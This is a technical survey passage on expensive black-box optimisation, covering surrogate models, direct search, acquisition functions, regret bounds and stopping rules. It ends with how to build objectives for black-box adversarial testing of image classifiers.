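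In the 2000s, Michael Powell reduced the number of points needed. His method picks the quadratic that passes through the available points and whose second derivatives differ least from those of an earlier model. His program NEWUOA uses this rule, so it can start with far fewer than 45 simulations for the four wells.

With a smooth objective and fully linear models, trust-region methods converge to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. This is usually a local minimum. An engineer who starts with a good layout of oil wells can expect to find a better one nearby, but a completely different layout might produce far more oil.

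### Direct search and its guarantees

Direct search optimises a function without fitting a model to it. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version. It evaluates points at a distance α from the current one, for example one step forwards and one step backwards along each variable. If one of them lowers the objective by more than a small amount such as cα², the search moves there and may lengthen the step. Otherwise it stays put and shortens the step.

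The proof of convergence uses the failures. Suppose none of the 2d steps along the variables lowered the objective by more than cα², and let L be a limit on how fast the slope can change. The slope at the current point is then at most

√d · α · (L/2 + c).

The slope shrinks to zero as the step does, so a user can stop when the step is small enough. But a failed round for four wells takes 16 simulations, or 48 hours.

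The proof fails if the function has kinks. An example is f(x, y) = |x − y| + 0.1|x + y| at the point (1, 1). Changing x or y alone raises the value, so this search never moves, even though decreasing both equally leads straight to the minimum at (0, 0). Mesh adaptive direct search (MADS), which Charles Audet and John Dennis published in 2006, avoids this problem by varying its directions. It places trial points on a grid whose spacing shrinks faster than the distance the search may move. This makes more directions available as the search continues, and it eventually tries directions arbitrarily close to every possible one.

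For functions with kinks but no jumps or infinitely steep parts, MADS converges to points that are Clarke stationary. This generalised version of zero slope is a weak condition, since the function −|x| meets it at x = 0, its maximum. Larson and colleagues knew of no limit on how many evaluations MADS might need. For smooth functions, they cite a proof that direct search with the cα² rule reaches a slope of ε within a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε².

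The Nelder–Mead method is more popular, and a standard MATLAB minimiser uses it, but it has weaker guarantees. It keeps d + 1 points, which form a triangle when there are two variables. It usually replaces the worst point by reflecting it through the others, and it can also stretch or contract the shape. In 1998, Ken McKinnon constructed smooth, strictly convex functions of two variables on which the triangle contracts forever towards a point that isn't stationary.

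None of these methods is guaranteed to find the global minimum. If the function is known only to be continuous, a guarantee requires queries that eventually come arbitrarily close to every permitted input. A global surrogate method can meet this condition if it keeps sampling every region, but the guarantee holds only in the limit and is of little use to someone who can run only 200 simulations. The practical reason to prefer a global surrogate is that it uses all the results so far to compare local minima that are far apart.

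Vu and colleagues describe a way to combine the two approaches, in which a surrogate ranks the trial points of a direct search so that the most promising are simulated first. If the search stops at the first success, a good ranking avoids most of the simulations in that round. The proof of convergence holds however the points are ranked.

### Tree ensembles and combined surrogates

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the inputs by questions such as "is the insulation mineral wool?" and predicts a constant for each final group. The spread of the trees' predictions serves as a rough standard error. Random forests easily handle categorical variables and conditional ones, such as the coordinates of a third well, which matter only if there is a third well. However, the predicted surface consists of flat steps, so it has no useful slope, and it stays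 constant beyond the data.

A user who doesn't know which surrogate suits a problem can fit several and average them,

s(x) = Σᵣ wᵣ sᵣ(x),

with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and are larger for models that predict left-out results well. This costs computing time but no further simulations. Vu and colleagues recommend it mainly as protection against relying on one badly fitted model.

### Random simulation output

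A reservoir simulation that draws the unknown geology at random returns a different amount of oil each time, even for the same wells, so the user wants to optimise the average result. Stochastic kriging, which Ankenman and colleagues introduced in 2010, extends the Gaussian process to this case. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Extrinsic uncertainty comes from not knowing the surface between the sampled inputs, and intrinsic uncertainty comes from the randomness of the simulation.

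The intrinsic variance τ²(x) may vary with x. If the user runs the simulation nᵢ times at xᵢ and averages the results, the average has variance τ²(xᵢ)/nᵢ. Stochastic kriging replaces the single noise variance used earlier with this amount, adding it to the i-th diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. According to *A tutorial on kriging-based stochastic simulation optimization* (2025), this term is the essential difference from ordinary kriging.

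The user now has to decide whether to repeat an old input or try a new one. The table shows the standard errors before and after a third run for the two-point example from the previous section (values 1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 2), assuming each value came from a single run with a noise variance of 0.4.

| Third run | Standard error at x = 0 | Standard error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.722 |
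| Repeat at x = 0 | 0.408 | 0.696 |
| New input, x = 1 | 0.507 | 0.476 |

The new input reduces total uncertainty more, but repeating x = 0 is better if the user needs to know whether it is really as bad as it looked. *Root Finding and Metamodeling for Rapid and Robust Computer Model Calibration* (2026) gives a rule that makes this choice automatically by comparing how much each option would reduce the variance over the whole region. *Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Stochastic Kriging* (2017) recommends basing the number of repetitions on the size of the noise relative to the variation of the surface.

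Noise is a greater problem for direct search, because one misleadingly good result can make a poor design the current best, and later designs then have to beat that result. Dzahini and colleagues describe repeated evaluations as the usual remedy.

### Constraints and failed runs

Some constraints can be checked without running a simulation. For example, a program can calculate the distance between two wells from their coordinates and reject a layout that violates a spacing limit. Other constraints can only be checked by simulation, such as a requirement that no room in the building overheats in summer. A constraint of this kind has the form g(x) ≤ 0, where g is a second black-box function.

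The simplest way to handle a constraint is to add a penalty to the objective and minimise f(x) + w·max(0, g(x)). If the weight w is too small, the minimum may lie among the forbidden designs. If it is very large, the sum rises steeply at the edge of the permitted region. A smooth surrogate fits this rise badly, and the best designs often lie at that edge. Vu and colleagues describe a more direct approach, which fits a separate surrogate to each constraint. Both f and g may be smooth even though the penalised sum isn't, and the search can avoid designs that the surrogates predict to be forbidden. This requires no extra simulations if one run returns both the energy use and the room temperatures.

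*CatMADS* (Audet, Diouane and colleagues, 2025), which extends MADS to categorical variables, uses a progressive barrier instead. This barrier combines all constraint violations into one number and allows forbidden designs if that number is below a threshold, which is lowered over time. The search can therefore cross a forbidden zone to reach a better permitted one. The older extreme barrier rejects every forbidden design, and Audet and colleagues consider it much less efficient.

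A hidden constraint appears only when a run crashes, perhaps because of a division by zero, and returns no value. CatMADS records the objective as +∞. This works for direct search, which only checks whether the point is better than the current one, but a surrogate cannot interpolate infinity. Replacing infinity with a large number creates another steep jump in the data. If the point is left out, the surrogate may keep predicting a low value there and the search may return to the same area. The user can instead fit a second model to past successes and failures, and query only where success is likely. *An adaptive surrogate optimization method for expensive black-box problems with hidden constraints* (Bai and Lan, 2024) combines several surrogates of the objective for such problems and reports good results on 50 test problems.

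### Whole numbers and categories

A search that treats whole-number inputs as continuous and then rounds them can run the same simulation twice, for example when it proposes 2.9 wells and then 3.2. Müller's framework fits the cubic radial basis function as if all variables were continuous, which keeps the surface smooth, but only considers whole-number values for these inputs during the search. When it creates a new candidate by randomly changing the best design, it changes a whole-number variable by at least one.

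Categories have no order, so the method has to define a distance between them. Counting mismatches makes all different categories equally distant, so mineral wool is as far from glass wool as from polystyrene. A Gaussian process can estimate a correlation for every pair of categories, but eight materials have 28 pairs, each of which needs data. CatMADS estimates only one weight per category, and the distance between two categories depends on the sum of their weights. It uses 20% of the evaluation budget on an initial design, then chooses the weights that best predict results left out from that design.

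CatMADS then tries the nearest combinations of categories in each round. With four insulation layers and six possible materials for each, there are 1,296 combinations, and it tries the nearest 36, the square root of the total. Its guarantee covers only these neighbours, so a distant combination may still be better.

### Benchmark comparisons

In *Benchmarking surrogate-based optimisation algorithms on expensive black-box functions*, Bliek, Guijt and colleagues (2023) compared six surrogate algorithms with random search on four realistic problems. They gave each algorithm 1,000 evaluations per run and repeated the runs five to ten times. The surrogate algorithms included Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, SMAC (which uses a random forest), HyperOpt (which models where good and bad results lie), and two of the team's own, MVRSM (which uses a piecewise linear model) and DONE (which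 uses a sum of random waves).

| Problem | Inputs | Time per evaluation | Best algorithms | Gaussian process against random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm layout | 10 continuous | 15 s | SMAC, MVRSM, DONE | No significant difference |
| Pipe shape | 10 continuous | 2–60 s | SMAC, HyperOpt, MVRSM | No significant difference |
| Industrial gas filter | 49 categorical | 28 s | Gaussian process, SMAC, MVRSM | Better |
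| Tuning a classifier's settings | 135 mixed | 1–8 s | SMAC, HyperOpt | No significant difference |

The Gaussian process did no better than random search on the two small continuous problems and did best on one with 49 categories, which is almost the opposite of what textbooks predict. The treatment of constraints may explain part of this. Overlapping wind turbines gave a fixed value of 0 and a forbidden pipe a fixed value of 2, so both functions had sudden jumps. DONE got stuck among the forbidden pipes even though it had found permitted ones early on. Bliek and colleagues also used default settings and a single acquisition function for the Gaussian process, and acknowledged that another kernel might have helped on the wind farm.

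They then trained several models on 500 randomly chosen results and tested them on the 1,000 best points that any algorithm had found. On the gas filter, the average error was 1.30 for the Gaussian process and 0.71 for XGBoost, another tree ensemble, yet the search that used the Gaussian process had the best result. MVRSM also clearly beat an algorithm that used the same model but explored less. Bliek and colleagues concluded that exploration matters more than the accuracy of the model.

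They also used the recorded computing times to calculate which algorithm would have won if the objective had been faster or slower to evaluate. Random search was generally the best choice when an evaluation took at most tens of milliseconds and there were at least a few seconds to spend. Many classifiers run that fast, but the result applies to them only if the limit is time rather than the number of queries.

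How surrogate methods compare with direct search depends strongly on the number of evaluations allowed. Müller gave each algorithm 500 evaluations on 15 problems, with 20 trials per problem. On about 20% of the problems, NOMAD, the standard program for MADS, needed four times as many evaluations as the best surrogate method to reach the same accuracy. But NOMAD had the best average result on two of the five problems for which Müller lists values, and tied for best on two more.

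Audet and colleagues allowed 250 evaluations per variable on 32 problems with categories. At the strictest tolerance, CatMADS solved about 70% of the problems without constraints, compared with 30% for the genetic algorithm they give as an example. They let the Bayesian optimisation program stop early because its full budget would have taken too long, so the comparison is hardly fair to it. The full budget is also generous. For a building with ten variables, it would allow 2,500 simulations, which would take 104 days at an hour each.

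### Learned components

Recent work replaces hand-written parts of these solvers with trained ones. In a small example, CatMADS learns a new distance between categories for each problem. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* surveys more ambitious designs. B2Opt trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to optimise with few function evaluations. Surr-RLDE uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to adjust an evolutionary algorithm while it runs, with a surrogate to reduce the number of evaluations needed during training. Q-Mamba learns such adjustments offline, from data already collected.

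These methods shift much of the work from the new problem to earlier ones. That suits a company that designs hundreds of similar buildings, but an engineer with a single unusual reservoir may have nothing suitable to train on. The survey also classes them as inexact methods, which aim for good solutions within a budget and do not guarantee the global optimum.

| Problem feature | Suitable surrogate or method | Reason |
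|---|---|---|
| Smooth function, few variables, very slow evaluations | Gaussian process | Its standard error shows where to explore |
| Hundreds of evaluations, several valleys | Cubic radial basis function | Quick to update, with no length scale to estimate |
| Smooth function and a good starting design | Local quadratic in a trust region | Needs few points and converges to a stationary point |
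| Kinks, and a budget of thousands | MADS | Needs only comparisons and tries every direction |
| Random output | Stochastic kriging | Separates noise from ignorance of the surface |
| Expensive constraints | One surrogate per constraint | Avoids the wall that a penalty creates |
| Runs that crash | Surrogate plus a model of failures, or MADS | No surrogate can interpolate a missing value |
| Whole numbers with a wide range | Radial basis function, queried only at whole numbers | Keeps the surface smooth and avoids repeated runs |
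| Many categories or conditional variables | Random forest | Splits need no distance between categories |

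## Choosing the next point and deciding when to stop

An acquisition function uses the surrogate to score each untried input, and the user next queries the input with the best score. Calculating a score takes far less time than running a twenty-hour simulation, so the user can compare thousands of inputs before choosing one.

### Why minimising the fitted surface gets stuck

The simplest score for a candidate point is the surrogate's prediction. Jones and colleagues showed how this score fails on a function of one variable that has a local minimum at x = 2.8 and lower values elsewhere. They evaluated the function at five points, several of them around x = 2, and fitted a Gaussian process whose minimum lay almost exactly at 2.8. A user who repeatedly queries the predicted minimum and refits the model will locate this local minimum accurately but never search elsewhere.

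Vu and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the surface has its minimum at a point the user has already evaluated. The search can then end at a point that isn't even a local minimum of the true function, because the surface may be flat there while the true function slopes downwards.

Querying the point with the largest standard error, x = 8.3 in the five-point example, does not solve the problem. The standard error depends only on where the earlier points lie, not on the results there, so this rule uses as many queries in hopeless regions as in good ones. Jones and colleagues considered it at least as bad as minimising the surface.

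### Expected improvement

Expected improvement combines the prediction ŷ and the standard error s. Let f_min be the lowest value so far. The value at an untried input is unknown, so the model treats it as a normal random variable Y with mean ŷ and standard deviation s. The improvement is f_min − Y if Y turns out lower than f_min, and zero otherwise. Its average is

EI = ∫ (f_min − y) p(y) dy, over all y below f_min,

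where p is the normal density. Substituting y = ŷ + su turns the upper limit into z = (f_min − ŷ)/s and splits the integral in two. The constant part gives (f_min − ŷ)Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The other part is −s times the integral of uφ(u) up to z, where φ is the standard normal density, and that integral equals −φ(z). So

EI = (f_min − ŷ) Φ(z) + s φ(z).

The derivative of this formula is −Φ(z) with respect to ŷ and φ(z) with respect to s, so a lower prediction or a larger standard error always raises the score.

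In the five-point example, expected improvement has two peaks, at x = 2.8 and x = 8.3. The peak at 2.8 is higher, so the next query goes to the local minimum. That query leaves little to gain nearby, and the highest expected improvement moves to x = 8.8.

*Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on Bayesian optimisation, traces expected improvement to a 1975 paper by Močkus and calls it the most widely used acquisition function. Expected improvement has no parameter to tune and usually works well when results are exact. According to the tutorial, more sophisticated acquisition functions do better when results are noisy or the function has many valleys. Vu and colleagues add that a search using expected improvement tends to examine the area around the first good point rather exhaustively before looking further away, because the formula uses the estimated standard error as if it were correct.

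### Probability of improvement, confidence bounds and the knowledge gradient

Probability of improvement is the chance that the value at x falls below a target T:

PI = Φ((T − ŷ)/s).

The lower confidence bound, ŷ − bs, is the prediction minus b standard errors, and the user queries the input where it is lowest. The table continues the two-point example, in which the best value is −0.5, and compares the candidates x = 1 and x = 3 using T = −0.5 and b = 2.

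| | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.267 | −0.380 |
| Standard error | 0.593 | 0.792 |
| Expected improvement | 0.027 | 0.260 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.098 | 0.440 |
| Lower confidence bound | −0.92 | −1.96 |

The input x = 3 is the better choice on all three scores, with both the lower prediction and the larger standard error. Of all possible inputs, x = 3.1 has the highest expected improvement, but its value of 0.261 is only slightly higher than the value at x = 3.

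The scores rank x = 2.1, right next to the best point, and x = 3 differently. At x = 2.1 the prediction is −0.524 and the standard error is 0.097, so the probability of improvement is 0.598, higher than at x = 3. Expected improvement is only 0.052, however, because the gain would be tiny. With T = −1, the probability of improvement falls to less than one in a million at x = 2.1 and to 0.217 at x = 3, so x = 3 again ranks higher. Vu and colleagues consider this sensitivity to T the main weakness of the method. They recommend trying several targets, from just below the best value to far below it, and querying all the resulting inputs. Under mild assumptions, the method eventually samples every part of the region, because the standard error around the best point shrinks until some distant point has a higher probability of improvement.

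The lower confidence bound is easy to understand, and the user can make the search explore more by increasing b. If b stays fixed, the search can permanently exclude the region that contains the global minimum. A version in which b grows slowly has the best-known theoretical guarantee in the field.

The knowledge gradient accounts for what a query would reveal about other inputs. It is the lowest prediction now minus the expected lowest prediction after the query. Suppose the user must finally choose one of x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The knowledge gradient is then 0.260 at x = 3, the same as expected improvement, but 0.107 at x = 1, four times the expected improvement there. A high result at x = 1 would suggest that the function is falling steeply there and will keep falling beyond x = 2, which would lower the prediction at x = 3. The knowledge gradient is most useful when results are noisy, because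 the lowest observed value may be low only by chance. Its drawback is computing time, since each score requires averaging over possible results and finding the lowest prediction for each.

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) compared three of these scores on artificial functions and on data from temperature and traffic sensors. On the temperature data, expected improvement and the confidence bound did about equally well and clearly beat the other methods. Probability of improvement matched them on the artificial functions and the traffic data. The choice among these scores therefore probably matters less than whether the standard errors are right.

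### Scores for radial basis functions

In place of the missing standard error, the weighted score of Regis and colleagues, which Vu and colleagues describe, uses the distance to the nearest evaluated point. It generates random candidates and rescales both the surface value and the distance to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It then queries the candidate with the lowest value of

λ · (surface score) + (1 − λ) · (distance score).

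The cubic surface fitted earlier to the values 9, 4 and 19 at x = 0, 5 and 10 has values of 5.32, 3.56 and 9.63 at the candidates x = 2, 4 and 7.5. Their distances to the nearest evaluated point are 2, 1 and 2.5. With a weight of λ = 0.95 on the surface value, the method selects x = 4, next to the surface's minimum. With λ = 0.5 it selects x = 2, and with λ = 0.2 it selects x = 7.5, the candidate farthest from any evaluated point. The method cycles through such weights, so it regularly searches both near the best point and far from it.

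The CORS algorithm queries the point where the surface is lowest, excluding any point within a certain radius of those already evaluated. With a radius of 2 in this example, it would query x = 3. The radius starts large and shrinks to zero, and then the cycle repeats.

Gutmann's method chooses the input where a target value T, set by the user below the surface's minimum, would be most plausible. This is the input at which a surface through all the data and T would be least bumpy. To find it, the method minimises the squared gap between T and the current surface, multiplied by a factor that grows without limit near evaluated points. The method resembles probability of improvement, which depends on the gap divided by the standard error, and it is just as sensitive to the target. The search is local when T is near the surface's minimum and global when T is very low.

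All of these scores take little computation and need no assumptions about probabilities. With suitable settings, the searches also eventually sample the whole region. But using distance to measure uncertainty treats every part of the region alike, whereas fitting a Gaussian process can reveal that one variable hardly matters.

### Maximising the acquisition function

Finding the point with the best score is itself a global optimisation problem, but the score has a known formula and is fast to evaluate. Expected improvement is zero at every evaluated point and positive in between, so it has many peaks. According to *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), some peaks arise because valleys of the objective reappear in the prediction, and each unexplored area adds another peak, even if the objective has only one valley.

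Jones and colleagues used branch and bound to maximise expected improvement. Their program divides the region into boxes and finds a lower limit on the prediction and an upper limit on the standard error within each box. Putting these two limits into the formula for expected improvement gives an upper limit on its value anywhere in the box. The program discards the box if this limit is below the best expected improvement already found, and splits it otherwise. This method finds the true maximum, but it was too slow for a function of six variables on a 1998 computer. Jones and colleagues therefore kept only the 50 best boxes, stopped after 500 rounds and finished with a local search, so they could no longer guarantee finding the true maximum.

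DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles") evaluates the score at the centre of each box and splits the boxes that are large or have a good score at the centre. It needs no bounds on the prediction or standard error. Another common approach runs a gradient method from many starting points and keeps the best result. Gradients are available because the surrogate is a formula, even though the objective is not.

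Gradient methods fail where the score is flat. In the two-point example, the prediction at x = 0.01 is more than 150 standard errors above the best value. Expected improvement there is so small that a computer rounds both it and its slope to zero, so a search that starts there cannot move. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that such flat regions become more common as the number of variables grows. Ament and colleagues (2023) address this by computing the logarithm of expected improvement directly. At 40 standard errors above the best value, with s = 1, expected improvement rounds to zero, but its logarithm is about −808 and still has a slope. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) points out that using the logarithm both avoids rounding errors and changes the surface that the gradient method climbs.

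Convergence proofs usually assume that the user finds the exact maximum of the acquisition function. *On Local Optimizers of Acquisition Functions in Bayesian Optimization* (2019) derives limits on how much a search loses in one step by using a local optimiser instead, started from one point or several. In the benchmarks in *mlr3mbo* (2026), which presents a software package for Bayesian optimisation, a stronger optimiser with a sufficient budget helped more often than not. This suggests that finding the maximum more accurately is worthwhile even though the surrogate is itself wrong.

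*Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) changes the score by extending expected improvement to also reward approaching a point where the slope is zero. It reports better results than ordinary and logarithmic expected improvement on functions sampled at random from Gaussian processes, with seven to nine variables. Such functions suit the surrogate, so the gain on a real simulation may be smaller.

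### Choosing several points at once

An engineer with ten computers can run ten simulations at the same time, but the ten inputs with the best scores usually lie side by side and would all reveal much the same thing. Batch expected improvement scores the whole set of q inputs:

qEI = average of max(0, f_min − min(Y₁, …, Y_q)).

The average is over joint draws from the Gaussian process. Two neighbouring inputs have almost the same value in every draw, so the second adds little. The average has no simple formula for large batches, so programs estimate it from random draws. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), which searches for drug molecules, uses a logarithmic version of this score.

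With the confidence bound, the user can build the batch one input at a time, because the standard error doesn't depend on the results. If the two-point example has a third candidate at x = 2.8, its bound is −1.81, second only to −1.96 at x = 3. Once x = 3 is in the batch, the standard error at x = 2.8 falls from 0.68 to 0.11, and the bound there rises to −0.66. The bound at x = 1 rises only to −0.81, so x = 1 becomes the second choice.

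Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012) analysed a rule of this type in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* and proved that choosing points in batches increases the total loss over all queries by only a constant factor, whatever the batch size.

### Efficient global optimisation on test functions

The algorithm of Jones and colleagues picks its initial points with a Latin hypercube, fits a Gaussian process that must pass the leave-one-out test, and chooses each later point by expected improvement. It refits the Gaussian process's parameters after every query and stops when the highest expected improvement is below 1% of the best value so far. They ran it on four standard functions.

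| Function | Variables | Initial points | Queries when it stopped | Error when it stopped | Queries to reach 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 21 | 28 | 0.2% | 28 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 21 | 32 | 0.1% | 32 |
| Hartman 3 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 1.7% | 35 |
| Hartman 6 | 6 | 65 | 84 | 1.9% | 121 |

Most of the queries went into the initial design. On the Branin function, the first three queries after that design essentially found all three minima. These query counts are very small for global optimisation, but the functions are smooth, noise-free and have at most six variables. Hartman 6 and Goldstein–Price also had to be log-transformed first.

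### Regret

Theorists measure a search by its regret. The regret of query t is r_t = f(x_t) − f\*, where f\* is the lowest possible value of f, and the cumulative regret R_T is the sum over the first T queries. Simple regret is the regret of the best query so far. It cannot exceed the average R_T/T, so if the average approaches zero, the best value found approaches f\*.

Srinivas and colleagues proved such a result for the confidence bound. Restated for minimisation, their rule queries the input where ŷ − √β_t · s is lowest. For a finite set D of possible inputs,

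β_t = 2 log(|D| t² π² / (6δ)),

where |D| is the number of inputs and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

R_T ≤ √(C · T · β_T · γ_T).

Here C = 8/log(1 + 1/τ²), where τ² is the noise variance, and γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that any T noisy results could reveal about the function. The total loss grows no faster than the square root of the product of the number of queries, a factor for the width of the confidence bounds, and a factor for how much there is to learn about the function.

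The proof has three steps:

1. β_t is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every true value stays within √β_t standard errors of its prediction throughout the search.
2. The chosen input has the lowest bound, so its bound is at most f\*. Its true value is at most 2√β_t standard errors above its bound, which means that a query can be bad only where the standard error is large.
3. A query where the standard error is large reveals a lot about the function. The total that the queries can reveal is at most γ_T, so there cannot be many bad ones.

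The theorem assumes that the function is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and a known kernel, that the noise is normal with known variance, and that the user finds the exact minimum of the bound. A second theorem covers continuous inputs if the kernel is smooth enough. A third replaces the assumption of a random draw with a known limit on the function's roughness, as measured by the kernel.

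With 1,000 possible inputs and δ = 0.1, the formula sets √β_t to 4.4 standard errors at the start and 6.9 after 1,000 queries. Srinivas and colleagues found that the search worked better when they divided β_t by five. This lowers √β_t to about 2 to 3 standard errors, but it no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

The guarantee is also weak for realistic budgets. For the p = 2 kernel and d variables, the bound grows like √(T (log T)^(d+1)). With six variables and all constants ignored, the resulting limit on average regret stays above one standard deviation of the function from the first few queries until about two billion. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) reduced the growth to √T · log T. Ignoring constants again, this limits average regret to 0.22 standard deviations after 1,000 queries, although the constants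 may be large.

In *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) proved that a branch-and-bound variant reduces regret almost exponentially when results have no noise and some regularity conditions hold, compared with roughly 1/√t when results are noisy.

Expected improvement had no comparable guarantee on cumulative regret until recently. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the average regret approaches zero for common kernels if the user adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as most software already does. The constant keeps the standard error above zero at evaluated points, so the search can return to the neighbourhood of a good point. The proof treats the kernel as fixed, while the 1998 algorithm refits it after every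 query.

### When to stop

Most users stop when the budget runs out, which requires no theory but may waste queries or end the search too soon. The 1% rule of Jones and colleagues stopped slightly early on both Hartman functions. They gave two reasons: the standard error may be slightly too small, and expected improvement measures the gain from only one more query, while the user wants to know the gain from all the remaining ones.

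They suggested using a stricter threshold or requiring the condition to hold several times in a row. Requiring it twice in a row reduced the errors to 0.5% and 0.6%. For Hartman 6, this must have taken at least 121 queries instead of 84, since the error did not reach 1% before then.

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the arbitrary threshold with the cost of evaluating an input. The search stops when no input has an expected improvement greater than its cost. The user has to express improvement and cost in the same units. For example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy would count each second as 0.00001 in accuracy.

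An equivalent form of the rule gives each input a fair value, the number g for which the expected improvement over g equals the cost of a query. In the two-point example with a cost of 0.1 per query, the fair value is −0.99 at x = 3 and −0.09 at x = 1. Only x = 3 is worth querying, because its fair value is below the best value so far, −0.5. The fair value also works as an acquisition function, known as the Pandora's Box Gittins index, and the user queries the input where it is lowest.

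Xie and colleagues proved that, if the model is right, the remaining regret plus the money spent under this rule is on average no higher than if the search stopped after the first query. This guarantee is modest, but in their experiments many other combinations of acquisition function and stopping rule did worse than stopping after the first query. On 35 tasks of tuning neural networks, their rule was among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 tasks, depending on the cost and the acquisition function. Simple rules, such as stopping after five queries without progress, did better on two of three image datasets in another benchmark.

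False stopping signals are common early in a search, when the fitted parameters still change a lot from one query to the next. A poor optimiser can also cause them by missing the input with the highest score. Xie and colleagues therefore ignored the signal during the first 20 evaluations, and in problems with many continuous variables they averaged it over 20 rounds.

Premature stopping is easy to overlook because the search ends with a small estimated regret and the true regret is unknown. Test functions with a known minimum reveal it. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) compared five rules on random functions of six variables, with 50 runs each. A run succeeded if its best value was within 0.1 of the optimum. The table gives the average number of iterations before stopping and the success rate, first for a search that knew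 the true kernel parameters and then for one that had to estimate them.

| Stop when | Known parameters | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The best point is probably good enough | 14 (96%) | 8 (20%) |
| The gap between confidence bounds is small | 40 (100%) | 10 (18%) |
| Expected regret has almost stopped changing | 7 (34%) | 7 (12%) |
| The acquisition function is small | 330 (66%) | 301 (64%) |
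| The new regret bound is small | 483 (100%) | 124 (72%) |
| The budget of 512 runs out | 512 (100%) | 512 (100%) |

The first two rules worked very well with the true parameters but failed in about four out of five runs without them. Each run began with only five points, whereas ten per variable would give about 60, so the early parameter estimates must have been poor. A larger initial design would probably prevent some of these failures. Wang and colleagues' new rule guarantees a good result only if the parameters are known, and even when they were, it saved just 6% of the budget.

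## Turning a classifier's failures into an objective

Surrogate methods need a number to minimise, but a classifier returns labels and perhaps scores. The tester therefore has to construct an objective from these outputs, and a poorly chosen objective gives the surrogate nothing to learn from.

### Why an error indicator is flat

The obvious objective, which is 1 if the classifier labels the changed picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't, gives the search no guidance, because every query returns 1 until one causes a misclassification and ends the search. If the first 20 queries all return 1, the maximum-likelihood formulas for a Gaussian process give μ̂ = 1 and σ̂² = 0. The model then predicts 1 everywhere with a standard error of zero, so expected improvement is zero everywhere. Zhang and Yu (2021) concluded in *BO-DBA* that a Gaussian process cannot usefully model such an indicator.

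*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* fits a surrogate even to a flat objective. It chooses the kernel parameters under a prior, an assumption about their likely values, which can keep the variance above zero. The standard error then still differs between inputs, and the search avoids inputs close to earlier queries. At this stage the surrogate only spreads the queries out, much like a space-filling design. The attack still fooled many image classifiers, so spreading queries over a well-chosen set of changes may sometimes be enough.

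### Margins between scores

If the classifier returns scores, the tester can measure how close it is to a mistake. Let Fᵢ(x) be the score of class i and y the correct class. The margin is

m(x) = F_y(x) − max Fᵢ(x), over all i other than y.

The margin is positive while the label is right and negative once another class scores higher than the correct one. The log-probability difference replaces each score with its logarithm and changes sign at the same point. For a targeted attack with target class t, the margin is the highest score among the other classes minus F_t, the score of class t.

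The table shows a picture of a dog and three changed versions, with made-up scores for three classes.

| Picture | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Margin | Log-probability difference | Margin for target "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 2.72 | 0.88 |
| Change A | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.87 | 0.81 |
| Change B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Change C | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

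The error indicator would be 1 for the first three pictures, although B is much closer to failure than the original. Only C fools the classifier, even though B has the lower score for "dog". So with more than two classes, the correct class's score alone doesn't show whether an attack has succeeded. B is also a better starting point than C for someone who wants the label "cat".

A tester can stop at the first objective value below zero, whereas an engineer wants the lowest value. With a target of T = 0, the probability of improvement is the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the next query succeeds.

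In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Suppose the score for "dog" falls from 0.9999 to 0.999 and "wolf" gains the difference. The margin falls by only 0.002, while the log-probability difference falls from 9.2 to 6.9. But if the service rounds its scores to two decimals, they are 1.00 and 0.00 both before and after the change, so the margin doesn't change and the log-probability difference is infinite.

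The logarithm also recovers something from inside the network. A typical network computes a raw score Zₖ, called a logit, for each class and converts it to a probability,

Fₖ = exp(Zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(Zᵢ).

The difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the normalising sum cancels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objectives for white-box targeted attacks on handwritten digits. In their average-case tests, the margin between logits produced an adversarial example every time. The margin between probabilities did so in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range. For one objective based on probabilities, the average slope was about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example.

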